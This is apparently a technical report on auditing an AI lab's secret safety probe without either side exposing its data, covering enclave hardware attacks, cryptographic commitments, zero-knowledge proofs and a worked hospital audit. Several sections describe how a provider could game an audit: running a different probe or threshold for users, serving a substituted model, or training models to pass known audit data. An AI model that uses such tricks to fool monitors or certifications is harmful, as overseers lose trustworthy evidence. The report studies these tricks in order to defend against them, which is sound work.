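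*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., September 2026) describes an attack that needs about $159 of parts and a few minutes alone with the server. The attacker's device drops selected writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data that the attacker has prepared. On Intel TDX, which the Gemini trial used, the researchers forged the attestation report of their own virtual machine. In TDX's default mode, they could also read the memory of someone else's virtual machine, with a 50% chance of success per attempt.

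The vendors say their products were never meant to stop physical attacks. After TEE.fail, AMD said it planned no fix because such attacks are outside the scope of its enclave technology, and Intel (2025) said the research did not change its earlier position on physical attacks. De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. They say a device could realistically be installed by technicians with access to the racks, through tampering during delivery, or through access compelled by the authorities.

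Other attacks need no physical access, only control of the software that manages the server, which a cloud provider has. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's enclaves that can read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. *SKYFALL* recovers data from AMD's protected virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache, and AMD assigned the flaw an official vulnerability number. Chip makers can often fix these flaws with updates, and a client can reject attestation reports from machines with outdated firmware, but this does not protect the client from a physical attack that the manufacturer does not intend to fix.

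A client can also verify a genuine enclave but send its data to a compromised machine, according to research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and reported in SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. Affected systems include Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp. The double-blind design also relies on tying the connection to the report, so an auditor should have specialists check how it does this before uploading anything.

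*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other H100s. The unencrypted links did not matter in the Gemini trial, which used a single H100, but they would matter for a larger model. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation encrypts both the memory and the links. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's protection depends on the main processor's enclave, so a flaw in Intel's or AMD's enclave technology can undermine it.

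The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. In an audit, the risk of such an attack depends largely on who owns the building that houses the server. If the lab also runs the cloud, as Google does, the client is trying to hide its data from a party that has physical access to the server. A cloud company with no stake in the audit would be a safer host, as long as both sides trust its staff.

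### Why evaluators' privacy gets less attention

The remaining risks in the Gemini trial fell on the evaluators, which seems to fit a pattern that Bucknall and colleagues describe in their 2025 position paper. They argue that most proposals for better access, like current practice, concentrate on protecting the developer. Several schemes that use cryptographic proofs assume that the developer can watch the whole audit. Another requires the developer to read and approve all of the auditor's code. Proposals for deeper access to a model usually keep the model on the developer's servers, where the developer can also see the test items.

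Bucknall and colleagues trace part of the imbalance to bargaining power. External evaluations were voluntary when they wrote, so a developer that disliked an evaluator's conditions could refuse the evaluation. Some developers promise certain customers not to retain any data, but Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether evaluators receive this promise or how evaluators would verify it. They also warn that a badly written legal requirement could reverse the imbalance and put the models' security at risk.

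An evaluator has reason to keep its choice of metric secret, as well as its test items. A developer that knows the evaluator will measure only recall can raise recall at the expense of other metrics. With a probe, it only has to lower the threshold, which also raises the false-positive rate.

One reason to let the developer watch is that it usually knows best how to test its own model. After one outside audit, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept this, but answer that developers could instead give evaluators more information about the model, even if the evaluators then have to rediscover some things themselves. Another objection to secret evaluations is that the public can't judge their quality. In response, they suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators, and that the amount of secrecy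 could depend on how sensitive the test is.

These arguments apply more strongly to a hospital's records than to a benchmark. A leaked benchmark loses its value, but its makers can write a new one, while patients can't replace their medical histories.

### What each method asks people to trust

Bucknall and colleagues also consider a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but both sides have to agree on someone to trust. The table compares this option with the others.

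| Method | The client's data stays private if | The lab's secrets stay private if |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's ordinary interface | the lab keeps its promise not to look at or store the data | the answers don't reveal too much |
| Neutral intermediary | the intermediary is honest and careful | the intermediary is honest and careful |
| Additive encryption, client receives scores | nobody breaks the encryption, now or later | the client gets too few scores to solve for the weights |
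| Enclave | the chip's keys stay secret, nobody tampers with the machine, and the approved program doesn't leak | the same conditions hold, and the results don't reveal too much |

The methods also differ in what a failure would expose. Under additive encryption, the lab's model and probe never leave its computers, so breaking the encryption reveals only the client's vectors. A broken enclave can expose the conversations, the probe and the model. For a company that spent heavily to train its model, this risk may be a stronger objection to enclaves than any an auditor could raise.

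The enclave protects data better against later attacks. A lab can store homomorphically encrypted vectors and wait for a quantum computer to decrypt them, whereas the enclave's memory key disappears when the audit ends. An attacker therefore usually has to act during the audit, although someone who recorded the uploads could try to decrypt them later if the connection did not use post-quantum encryption.

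The enclave also gives better evidence about the calculation. A client that receives an encrypted score can't tell which weights the lab used. In Bicakci's design, the enclave signs a record that links hashes of the model and the input to the output. Zero-knowledge proofs could establish the same link without trusted hardware, but Bicakci thinks they are still too slow for large language models.

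Bicakci suggests combining the two approaches, with an enclave for the model and encryption for small, sensitive calculations. In a probe audit, the enclave could compute the activation and encrypt it under the client's key, and the lab could apply the probe on its own computers. The probe's weights would then never enter the enclave, and the lab would know that every vector came from real text rather than invented coordinates. But the client's conversations and the lab's model would still depend on the hardware for protection, and a lab willing to put its model into an enclave has little reason to keep a few thousand probe weights out.

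## Is the audited probe the deployed one? Attacks on cryptographic certification

Without an enclave, the client has to trust the lab's claim that it runs the audited probe on its users. The lab could use a better probe for the audit, or subtract 3 from the bias only for the audit, which lowers every score by 3 and removes some false alarms. It could also report a threshold that it doesn't use. In the nine-conversation example, if the lab tells the auditor that its threshold is 4.5 but uses 2.5, the audit finds a false-positive rate of 20% when the rate for users is 40%.

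Customers of language models have the same problem with the model itself. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers that advertise one model and serve another, such as a smaller one. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that a provider may do this on only a small fraction of requests, which is the hardest case to detect. These customers can at least study the answers they get, but a probe's flag often has no visible effect, since in a system like Anthropic's it only triggers a second check.

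### Certificates that hold only for the audit

Cryptographers have designed schemes that certify a secret model. The provider publishes a commitment, which fixes the model without revealing it, and then proves that this model meets some standard on a set of test data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines nine such schemes. Four certify accuracy (zkCNN, ezDPS, a decision-tree scheme by Zhang and others, and a scheme by Kang and others), four certify fairness (Confidential-PROFITT, OATH, FairProof and P2NIA), and one, Confidential-DPproof, certifies that the provider trained with differential privacy.

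Luck and colleagues found no error in the cryptography. The weak point is the step from the audit data to new data of the same kind, which is safe only if the provider could not prepare for the audit. Six of the nine schemes are at least partly vulnerable:

| Scheme | What it takes for granted | What can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and others, zkCNN, ezDPS | The provider has not prepared for the audit data | All three allow audits on public data, which the provider can study first |
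| Confidential-PROFITT | The provider commits to its true training data | The provider can commit to data chosen to pass |
| Confidential-DPproof | Nobody's record appears in the training data more than once | Extra copies weaken that person's privacy, but the certificate stays the same |
| P2NIA | The model's owner supplies honest test data and answers | The owner can choose both |

Luck and colleagues simulated a dishonest provider that knows the audit data in advance. They trained models by ordinary methods, but on data prepared so that the models would do well on the audit items and badly elsewhere. The proofs remain valid because the provider did train the model it committed to. In one attack, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. In the fairness tests, the gap between how often a model gave men and women a favorable prediction was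 close to 0 in the audit and close to 1 in use. Knowing only part of the audit data was often enough, and two common statistical tests failed to detect the prepared training data.

The main experiments used decision trees, which are easy to steer in this way. The effect on neural networks was smaller. On US employment data, the networks averaged 88.82% on the audit items and 69.83% on other data.

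P2NIA is the extreme case because the auditor brings no data. The model's owner feeds part of its training data into a generator of synthetic data, then sends the auditor the synthetic records and the model's answers. The auditor has no proof that the answers came from the model, so the owner can replace them with better ones. Luck and colleagues argue that adding proofs of the training and of every answer would not fix the scheme, because the owner would still know the test in advance. A lab that reports its probe's error rates on its own test set asks for similar trust.

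A linear probe also has enough adjustable weights for such an attack. In an earlier example, weights of the form (5 − t, 2 − t, t) gave two known activations the same scores for every t. A lab could keep both scores while giving a third activation a score of 1 (t = 3) or 27 (t = −10). In general, a lab can choose 4,096 weights to produce any scores on up to 4,096 known activations, as long as none of these is a weighted sum of the others. Real conversations resemble each other, so a probe that scores 1,000 of them well can less easily score similar ones badly, but the audit alone can't rule this out.

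Encrypting the audit data prevents this attack, because the lab can't prepare for activations it never sees. The client can reuse the same conversations after the lab changes its probe. Auditors who reveal their test data have to collect new data for each audit, as Luck and colleagues point out. Encrypting a public benchmark doesn't help, since the lab can guess which one it is.

Luck and colleagues mainly propose changing the order of the steps, so that the provider commits to its model before the auditor draws the test data at random, and then proves the result. Kang and others already used this order in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022), where both sides also pay a deposit and a provider that can't prove its claimed accuracy loses its money. With 10,000 random test items, Luck and colleagues can guarantee, with less than a one in 1,000 risk of failure,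 that a model that passes has a true error rate at most 4 percentage points above the standard. With 40,000 items, the margin shrinks to 2 points. The formula behind these figures overestimates the number of items needed for rare events such as false alarms, so a probe audit can use fewer.

### Committing to the weights and the threshold

The simplest commitment uses a hash, the same kind of fingerprint that identifies software in an enclave. The lab puts its weights, bias and threshold into one file, adds a long random number and publishes the file's hash. Nobody can recover the file from the hash, and the lab can't find a different file with the same hash. The random number prevents anyone from guessing the file's contents and checking each guess against the hash. If the lab hashed only a 16-bit threshold, for example, anyone could try all 65,536 possible values.

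A hash is awkward to calculate with, so an encrypted audit needs a commitment that supports arithmetic. Paillier ciphertexts can serve as one. The lab generates its own key and publishes an encryption of each weight under it. Each ciphertext decrypts to exactly one number, so the lab can't change the weights later, but the client can still calculate with the encrypted weights.

A lab that encrypts its weights for the client, as in Pretzel, already publishes such ciphertexts. The client computes the weighted sum itself, so the lab cannot use other weights for the audit. The lab only has to prove that it decrypted the result correctly. If it reports 16, for example, the client subtracts 16 from the encrypted result, and the lab proves that the difference encrypts 0. *Secure Weighted Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) includes a proof of this kind for Paillier encryption.

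### Proving a score without showing the weights

If the client encrypts its data instead, the lab computes the weighted sum and has to prove that it used the committed weights. It can do so with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For a linear score, the proof takes three messages:

1. The lab picks a vector m of large random numbers, one for each weight, and commits to it. It returns the encrypted score w·x together with an encrypted dummy score m·x.
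2. The client picks a random number e and sends it to the lab.
3. The lab reveals the vector v = m + e·w. The client combines the commitments to m and w to check that v is correct, then checks that v·x = m·x + e·(w·x).

Suppose the committed weights are (2, 5) and the activation is (3, 2), so the score is 16. The lab picks m = (70, 40), which gives a dummy score of 290. If the client picks e = 4, the lab reveals v = (78, 60). The client calculates 78·3 + 60·2 = 354, which matches 290 + 4·16.

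A lab that secretly used the weights (1, 5) would return a score of 13, and the check would fail because 290 + 4·13 is only 342. To pass, the lab would have to return a dummy score of 302, which works only for e = 4. It has to send the dummy score before it learns e, so if e has 128 bits, the lab has practically no chance of guessing e. The vector v doesn't reveal w because the random numbers in m hide it, though these numbers would have to be much larger than in this example.

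One vector m is enough for a whole batch, because the lab can return a dummy score for every conversation before the client picks e. With d = 4096 and Paillier commitments, the proof adds about 3 MiB per batch and one ciphertext per conversation. If the client receives only flags, the lab also has to prove that the comparison used the committed threshold, which takes a more complicated proof.

*Practically Efficient Secure Computation of Rank-based Statistics Over Distributed Datasets* (2023) describes a similar three-message proof for a single product. A lab's proof has to cover the whole sum, because if the lab applied the single-product proof to each weight separately, the client could decrypt each product and divide it by the corresponding entry of its own x to get the weight.

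More general systems can prove the same thing. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) shows how a server can prove that it computed an encrypted reply from the client's encrypted query and its own secret input. The closest precedent for a probe audit is *pvCNN* (2022), which tests a secret image-recognition network on encrypted test data and proves the results.

Proving a linear function takes a modest amount of computation. *Certified but Private* (2026) includes proofs for matrix equations such as A = BC + D. A batch of scores has this form, with activations in B, weights in C and the bias in D. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, write that modern proof systems handle sums of products directly, while non-linear functions need large lookup tables. They cite a time of 463 seconds on a server processor for committing to a list of 268 million numbers and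 proving a statement about it. Scoring 1,000 conversations with d = 4096 involves about 4 million products, so at the same rate the commitment and proof would take about 7 seconds.

### The link to the live service

The commitment and the proof tie the audit to one fixed probe, but the lab could still run another probe on its users. To prove that the committed probe raised a flag in a live conversation, the lab has to prove both the probe's weighted sum and the model's entire computation up to the layer that the probe reads. Without the second proof, the lab could run the committed probe on invented activations instead of ones from its real model.

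Such proofs take a lot of computation. Xia and colleagues give a proving time of almost 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model reading 2,048 tokens. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times, and *Sable* (2026) notes that FlashProve works with contexts of 1,024 tokens. This overhead may fall quickly. Xia and colleagues also list a company, Attestable, whose blog reports proofs at 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100.

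Song (2026) also points out in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve and similar systems prove a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while the live model uses rounded fractions. The two can diverge on long texts, which could push a probe's score across the threshold. Song's system proves the live computation but checks only a random sample of its parts, weighted by how much computing each part takes. At the default setting, a provider can skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

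This is a sensible design against providers that want to save money, but it would miss a substituted probe. A linear probe with d = 4096 needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion. The probe is therefore about one two-millionth of the computation, and a check that selects operations in proportion to computation would almost never select it. Song leaves external classifiers out of scope unless the provider commits to them separately. A system for certifying probes would have to check the probe every time.

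The lab could avoid most of the proving work by proving only some conversations. It would commit to each decision to flag or not flag as it made it, and an auditor would later demand proofs for a random selection. If the lab uses a different probe on a share ρ of conversations, k proofs catch it with probability 1 − (1 − ρ)^k. For ρ = 5%, 60 proofs give a 95% chance of catching it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to prove one inference of a 7-billion-parameter model with the older system zkLLM, so 60 proofs would take about six and a half hours. Users would have to help, because otherwise the lab could leave out conversations or invent them. OATH already works somewhat like this, with customers taking part in the audit and the auditor collecting commitments to their queries and the model's answers.

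Even a proof of every flag would not show what the lab does with the flags. The lab could ignore them or add a second probe that it never committed to. An audit can also become out of date when an honest lab updates its model, because the new version produces different activations and the same probe weights then give different scores. The lab therefore has to commit to the model as well as the probe, and updating either one requires a new audit.

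Auditors can use fewer resources by sending test conversations through ordinary customer accounts and comparing the refusals with the committed probe's flags. This works only if a flag has a visible effect and the lab doesn't recognise the accounts. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that checks based only on outputs are often unreliable against realistic substitution. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows how attested hardware can prove that a named open-source safeguard ran before a response, though a malicious developer could still trick the safeguard.

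### Checking the client

The lab also needs protection against a dishonest client. Re-randomising a reply hides the weights only if N has no factor in common with (p − 1)(q − 1), and a malicious client could choose p and q to break this rule. The lab can test the key by asking the client for the N-th roots of random numbers modulo N. With a proper key, every number has exactly one root, which the client can compute. For example, with N = 35, the root of 2 is 18. If an odd N breaks the rule, at most a third of the numbers have a root, so a cheating client's chance of passing a test with 81 random numbers is about one in 2^128.

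Both sides should derive these numbers from a hash of N. If the lab chose them, it could include one of the client's ciphertexts and use the N-th root it gets back to decrypt that ciphertext. The test doesn't show that N is hard to factor, but a weak N endangers only the client's own data. If the lab makes a Paillier key for its commitments, the client should run the same test on that key, because a malformed key could let the lab open one commitment to several different values.

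Even with a proper key, the client could send numbers outside the agreed range, which would let it read many weights from one score. A range proof shows that an encrypted number lies within certain limits without revealing the number. In the simplest kind, the client encrypts each binary digit separately, proves that each ciphertext contains a 0 or a 1, and proves that the digits, multiplied by their place values, add up to the number (for 5, 4·1 + 2·0 + 1·1). An activation with 4,096 entries of 16 bits has 65,536 digits, whose Paillier ciphertexts alone take up 32 MiB, although newer range proofs are much more compact. The lab could instead hide the higher digits of each score with random ones, as described earlier, but its own proof would then have to cover the random digits too.

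A range proof can't show that a vector came from a conversation. A client can stay within the range and still send a vector of zeros with a single 1, which reveals one weight. In *VFEFL* (2025), a scheme for training a model jointly on many people's data, clients prove how closely their encrypted vectors align with a reference vector. A lab could ask for a similar proof to exclude the strangest inputs, but a determined client would find unusual vectors that pass. If the client runs a public model, it could prove that it computed the activation from some text. At 388 seconds each, 1,000 such proofs would take about 108 hours, and the client could still have written the texts itself to learn about the probe. The lab can limit what a client learns, without any proof about the inputs, by capping queries or returning only totals.

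False labels are the hardest to check because checking them requires understanding the text. Suppose a client has 1,000 conversations labelled harmless, but 20 of them are really requests for help with an attack, and the probe flags 16 of those. A probe with an actual false-positive rate of 1% would appear to have a rate of about 2.6%. A client might mislabel conversations through carelessness, or deliberately if it competes with the lab.

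The client can commit to its texts and labels before the audit, so that a reviewer both sides trust can later open a random sample and check the labels. If 2% of the labels are false, a sample of 150 contains at least one false label about 95% of the time. The reviewer has to read private conversations, so an audit on medical records would need a reviewer who is legally allowed to see them. The review also can't settle labels on which reasonable people disagree, such as the label for a question about lethal doses from someone who says they are a pharmacist.

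## One audit worked through with numbers

Suppose a hospital group runs an open-weight language model on its own computers and wants to know how often a lab's secret probe would flag its harmless conversations. The arithmetic in this example follows from the published protocols. The probe is linear, with d = 4096, and takes activations from one layer of the same model, averaged over tokens. The hospital group is the client, so it computes the activations itself and reduces each conversation to one vector.

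### How many conversations it takes

Because a flag is a yes or a no, the share s of flagged conversations in a random sample of n has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula and the usual 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. To pin down a rate near 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, the hospital needs

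n = 1.96² · 0.01 · 0.99 / 0.002² ≈ 9,508

harmless conversations. That is more than twice the 4,097 scores from which a client can solve for the weights and the bias. If the lab returns exact scores, the hospital can't reach this precision without also receiving enough to copy the probe.

| Harmless conversations | Margin around a rate of 1% | What exact scores reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±0.62 points | part of the weights, perhaps enough for a close copy |
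| 4,096 | ±0.30 points | everything except one remaining unknown |
| 9,508 | ±0.20 points | all weights and the bias |
| 38,032 | ±0.10 points | all weights and the bias |

The hospital needs fewer conversations if it only wants to check that the true false-alarm rate is below about 1%. If the probe flags none of 300 conversations, the hospital can be 95% confident that it is. But a single false alarm fails this test, so a probe with an acceptable rate of 0.3% would fail 59% of the time.

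The sample sizes assume that the conversations are independent, but ten conversations about one patient aren't independent. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one calculated by assuming independence. If the same ratio applied to the hospital's sample, the hospital would need about nine times as many conversations, or 86,000. It can mostly avoid this by drawing at random from a much larger archive, so that few conversations concern the same patient.

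The closest real precedent returned raw outputs. *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (Soin, Bhatu and colleagues, 2021) tested a chest X-ray model on 1,149 images from seven sites in the US and India, using secure two-party computation so that neither side had to show its material to the other. The hospital's side received 14 probabilities per image, about 16,000 numbers in total, which is far fewer than the model's 7 million parameters. A linear probe has so few weights that returning raw outputs in the same way would reveal all of them.

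### Returning only the total

The hospital wants one number, the count of flagged conversations. It can get this with additive encryption if the two sides first run the comparison protocol that leaves each of them with one random-looking bit per conversation. Call the client's bit a and the lab's bit b. The flag is 1 if they differ. The audit then takes three round trips for the whole batch:

1. The client encrypts its activations. The lab computes each encrypted score, subtracts its threshold, adds a random mask and returns the result, which the client decrypts.
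2. The two sides compare the masked score with the mask, which gives them a and b.
3. They count the flags as described earlier. The client sends its encrypted bits, and the lab returns one encrypted total.

In the last step, the lab turns each encrypted a into an encrypted flag with the formula

flag = b + (1 − 2b) · a

The formula is correct in all four cases:

| a | b | b + (1 − 2b) · a | Do the bits differ? |
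|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | no |

With Paillier encryption, the lab's reply for n conversations is

E(b₁ + … + b_n) · E(a₁)^(1 − 2b₁) · … · E(a_n)^(1 − 2b_n) mod N²

Each exponent is 1 or −1, so the lab either keeps a ciphertext or inverts it. If the four rows of the table were four conversations, the b's would add up to 2, the other terms would add up to 1 − 1 = 0, and the client would decrypt a total of 2. As with a score, the lab must encrypt the first factor with fresh randomness, or a malicious client could recover the individual flags.

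Joye and Petitcolas do not count flags. This example adds that step, and the combined protocol would need its own security proof.

The total lies between 0 and 9,508, so it carries at most log₂(9,509), or 13.2 bits, compared with 65,536 bits in the weights. Individual flags would reveal more, though less than one bit each in an honest audit. When 99% of the answers are "no", flags carry about 0.08 bits each on average, or about 770 bits for the whole sample.

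### Traffic and computing time

With a 2048-bit N, each encrypted activation takes 2 MiB, so the hospital uploads about 19 GiB. The comparisons and the encrypted bits add about 120 KiB per conversation, or 1.1 GiB across all conversations. Sending everything takes about half an hour at 100 megabits per second.

Encryption takes longer. At the earlier estimate of 41 seconds per vector, the hospital would need 108 hours on one core, or 1.7 hours on a 64-core server. The comparisons would add several hours on one core.

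Most of this overhead disappears if the lab encrypts its weights instead. Total traffic falls to about 1.1 GiB, nearly all of it for the comparisons. The client still encrypts the digits of its masks, so a lab that broke the client's key years later could work out every conversation's score, but not the activation behind it.

Soin and colleagues used a model with many non-linear layers, and each X-ray took 15 minutes and 60 GB of traffic, almost three times the traffic of this entire audit. Microsoft's *EzPC*, a blog post about the same trial, reports that a test set of about 500 images took five days and cost less than $100. Soin and colleagues argue that even this can be quicker than ordinary validation, because the legal agreements for sharing patient data can take months. Encryption did not noticeably change the results, and the average AUROC was 0.89 on one test set and 0.90 on the other,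 both with and without it.

### What the hospital can do with a total

Suppose the client decrypts a count of 120 flags. The measured false-positive rate is 120/9,508 = 1.26%, with a margin of 0.22 percentage points. If the lab advertised a rate of 1%, the hospital would expect between 76 and 114 flags, so a count of 120 would be fairly good evidence that the probe does worse than advertised on the hospital's conversations.

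The hospital can't tell from the total which conversations caused the false alarms, so its staff have much more labelling to do. If they could see the flags, they would only have to read the 120 flagged conversations to confirm they were harmless. Without the flags, they have to check all 9,508 in advance. At one minute each, that takes 158 hours instead of two.

Some statistics also require the individual flags. *evalci* (2026), a library for calculating error bars on evaluations, needs a table of items, which this client doesn't have. Suppose the lab retrains its probe and the total for the same conversations drops from 120 to 95. If the hospital treats the two totals as independent samples, the improvement is 0.26 ± 0.30 points and could be due to chance. If the new probe removed 25 false alarms and added none, comparing the flags conversation by conversation gives an improvement of 0.26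 ± 0.10 points, which is almost certainly real for conversations of this kind. Miller recommends item-by-item comparisons because they are usually more precise.

The two sides can get the missing information without revealing any flags. For each conversation, the hospital writes down 1 if its bits from the two audits differ and 0 if they match. The lab does the same with its own bits. They then run the counting step on these new bits to get the number of conversations on which the two probes disagree, which is all the hospital needs to calculate the smaller margin. The hospital must use the same conversations in the same order in both audits, and both sides must keep their bits from the first audit.

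### What remains exposed

Totals protect individual flags only in large batches. If the probe flags 1% of harmless conversations, the total for a batch of 50 is 0 about 60% of the time, and the client then knows all 50 flags. The lab could require a minimum batch size, but a malicious client can fill a large batch with copies. It submits one copy of the first vector, two of the second, four of the third and so on up to 4,096 copies of the thirteenth. The binary digits of the total are then the flags of the 13 vectors. The lab can't spot the copies because each fresh encryption looks different.

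At thirteen flags per audit, an attacker would need about 6,400 audits to collect the roughly 83,000 chosen flags that might produce a close copy of the probe. This attack therefore poses little risk to a lab that allows a few audits a year.

To guard against a client that repeats an audit with one extra conversation, the lab can add the same noise as before, with a standard deviation of 1.4 flags. In a sample this large, the noise changes the measured rate by only about 0.015 points. A client that uses copies can still read ten of the 13 flags, because a vector with eight or more copies stands out from the noise. Repeating the audit many times would average out the noise, so the lab also has to limit the number of audits.

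The protocol assumes that both sides follow the rules, so the lab still needs proof that each value the client encrypted is 0 or 1. *PrivDNN* (2026), which proposes a way to run partly encrypted neural networks, describes another attack, in which a malicious client sends the server encrypted model weights in place of an intermediate result, and the server decrypts and returns them. A lab that encrypts its weights would be vulnerable to this if it returned decrypted scores, but here the lab uses the decrypted number only in a comparison.

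*Muse* exposed the danger of malicious clients. Chandran, Gupta and colleagues followed it with a protocol meant to stop such clients while being about as efficient as a semi-honest protocol. Protocols of this kind enforce the rules of the computation, but a client can still learn from the answers it is entitled to.

Even more simply, a malicious lab can ignore the hospital's ciphertexts and return a fresh encryption of 95. The hospital can make this risky by also sending batches of known attack requests, which should produce high totals. Since all batches look alike, a lab that invents its totals has to guess which is which. This check does not catch a lab that runs a different probe from the deployed one. *Fusion*, by Dong, Weng and colleagues, raises the similar problem of a server that secretly uses a low-quality model.

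The hospital's privacy is also at risk if it publishes the total. The lab could secretly replace its probe with a detector for a particular diagnosis, run it on one conversation, and return an encryption of 94 plus the detector's output, which is 0 or 1. When the hospital reports 94 or 95, the lab learns whether the conversation concerned that diagnosis. In *PrivDNN*, a model owner can similarly choose weights of 0 and 1 to expose the client's input, but the client would notice because the model's accuracy would collapse, whereas a total of 95 would look normal to the hospital. To rule out this attack, the lab has to prove that it computed the total correctly.

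### Why AUROC is harder to obtain

For a count, the two sides compare each conversation's score with one threshold. AUROC depends on the order of the scores, so they have to compare the scores of different conversations. If the hospital adds 500 target conversations, there are about 4.75 million pairs of one target and one harmless conversation. Comparing every pair would take about 550 GiB of traffic. *Accurate, private, secure, federated U-statistics with higher degree* (2026) gives a formula that needs four comparisons and two multiplications per pair, partly because it also compares the labels. The hospital knows the labels, so one comparison per pair is enough.

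Soin and colleagues avoided the problem because the hospital's side received the raw outputs and could calculate AUROC in the ordinary way. Sorting the scores takes fewer comparisons than checking every pair, but when the scores must stay hidden, the parties have to sort them without seeing the order. *ppAURORA* (Ünal, Pfeifer and Akgün, 2021) does this with three servers and computes the exact AUROC. The protocol protects the data if at most one server is corrupt, so a lab and a client would need a third party that each trusts not to collude with the other.

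Ties complicate the calculation further. If five targets and five harmless items all have the same score, the correct value is 0.5, but a simple formula gives 1 when the targets come first in the list and 0 when they come last. Ünal and colleagues therefore have a second version of the protocol that handles ties but requires slightly more communication. They also withhold the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, because a recipient could use it to reconstruct the underlying data.

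An approximate AUROC is easier. The lab can return totals at several thresholds, and the client can draw straight lines between the points and measure the area underneath. *Enabling Privacy-preserving Model Evaluation in Federated Learning via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) uses this method, called the trapezoidal rule, on encrypted data. *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves* (2025) describes an earlier method that adds noise to statistics at evenly spaced points. With only a few thresholds, the result can be quite inaccurate. In the example with nine conversations, the thresholds 2.5, 4.5 and 6.5 give an area of 0.90, while the true AUROC is 0.85. Each additional threshold gives the client two more totals, one for targets and one for harmless conversations.

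The client can instead compare a random sample of pairs, which is one of two methods in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026). This suits a linear probe, because the difference between two scores is itself a weighted sum:

(w·x + b) − (w·y + b) = w·(x − y)

The probe's bias, b, cancels out. The client submits the difference between a target conversation's activation x and a harmless conversation's activation y as if it were a single conversation's activation, and the lab uses a threshold of 0 and no bias. The total is the number of pairs in which the target scores higher. With 10,000 random pairs and an AUROC of 0.9, sampling the pairs adds a margin of error of about 0.006, on top of the uncertainty from having only 500 targets. The audit would need about as much traffic as the original count.

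### Four versions of the same audit

The hospital could also use a secure enclave instead of the cryptographic comparison. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes the same choice between hardware and cryptography for collecting sums from people's phones. Since the model here is public, the enclave only has to hold the hospital's activations (74 MiB), their labels, and the lab's weights, bias and threshold (about 8 KiB). It would perform 39 million multiplications, which take an ordinary processor less than a second. Trask and colleagues expect evaluations of the largest proprietary models to need clusters of enclaves, but this audit would need only one. For the lab, a breach of the enclave would expose the probe but no proprietary model.

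The table compares the options for 9,508 conversations. The traffic figures for encryption assume a 2048-bit N, and the smaller ones are for the version in which the lab encrypts its weights.

| | Raw scores | Individual flags | One total | Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the client learns | every score, and therefore the weights and bias | which conversations the probe flags | how many conversations the probe flags | what the approved program releases, such as one total |
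| What the lab learns | the number of conversations | the number of conversations | the number of conversations | the number of conversations, and anything else the program releases |
| Traffic | 19 GiB or 9 MiB | 20 GiB or 1.1 GiB | 20 GiB or 1.1 GiB | about 74 MiB |
| Probes covered | linear, with an average over tokens or a single token | the same | the same | any |
| Trust needed | the client trusts the encryption, and the lab trusts the client not to solve for the weights | both sides follow the protocol or prove that they do | the same, and the lab limits the number of audits | both sides trust the chip maker, the machine's host and the program |
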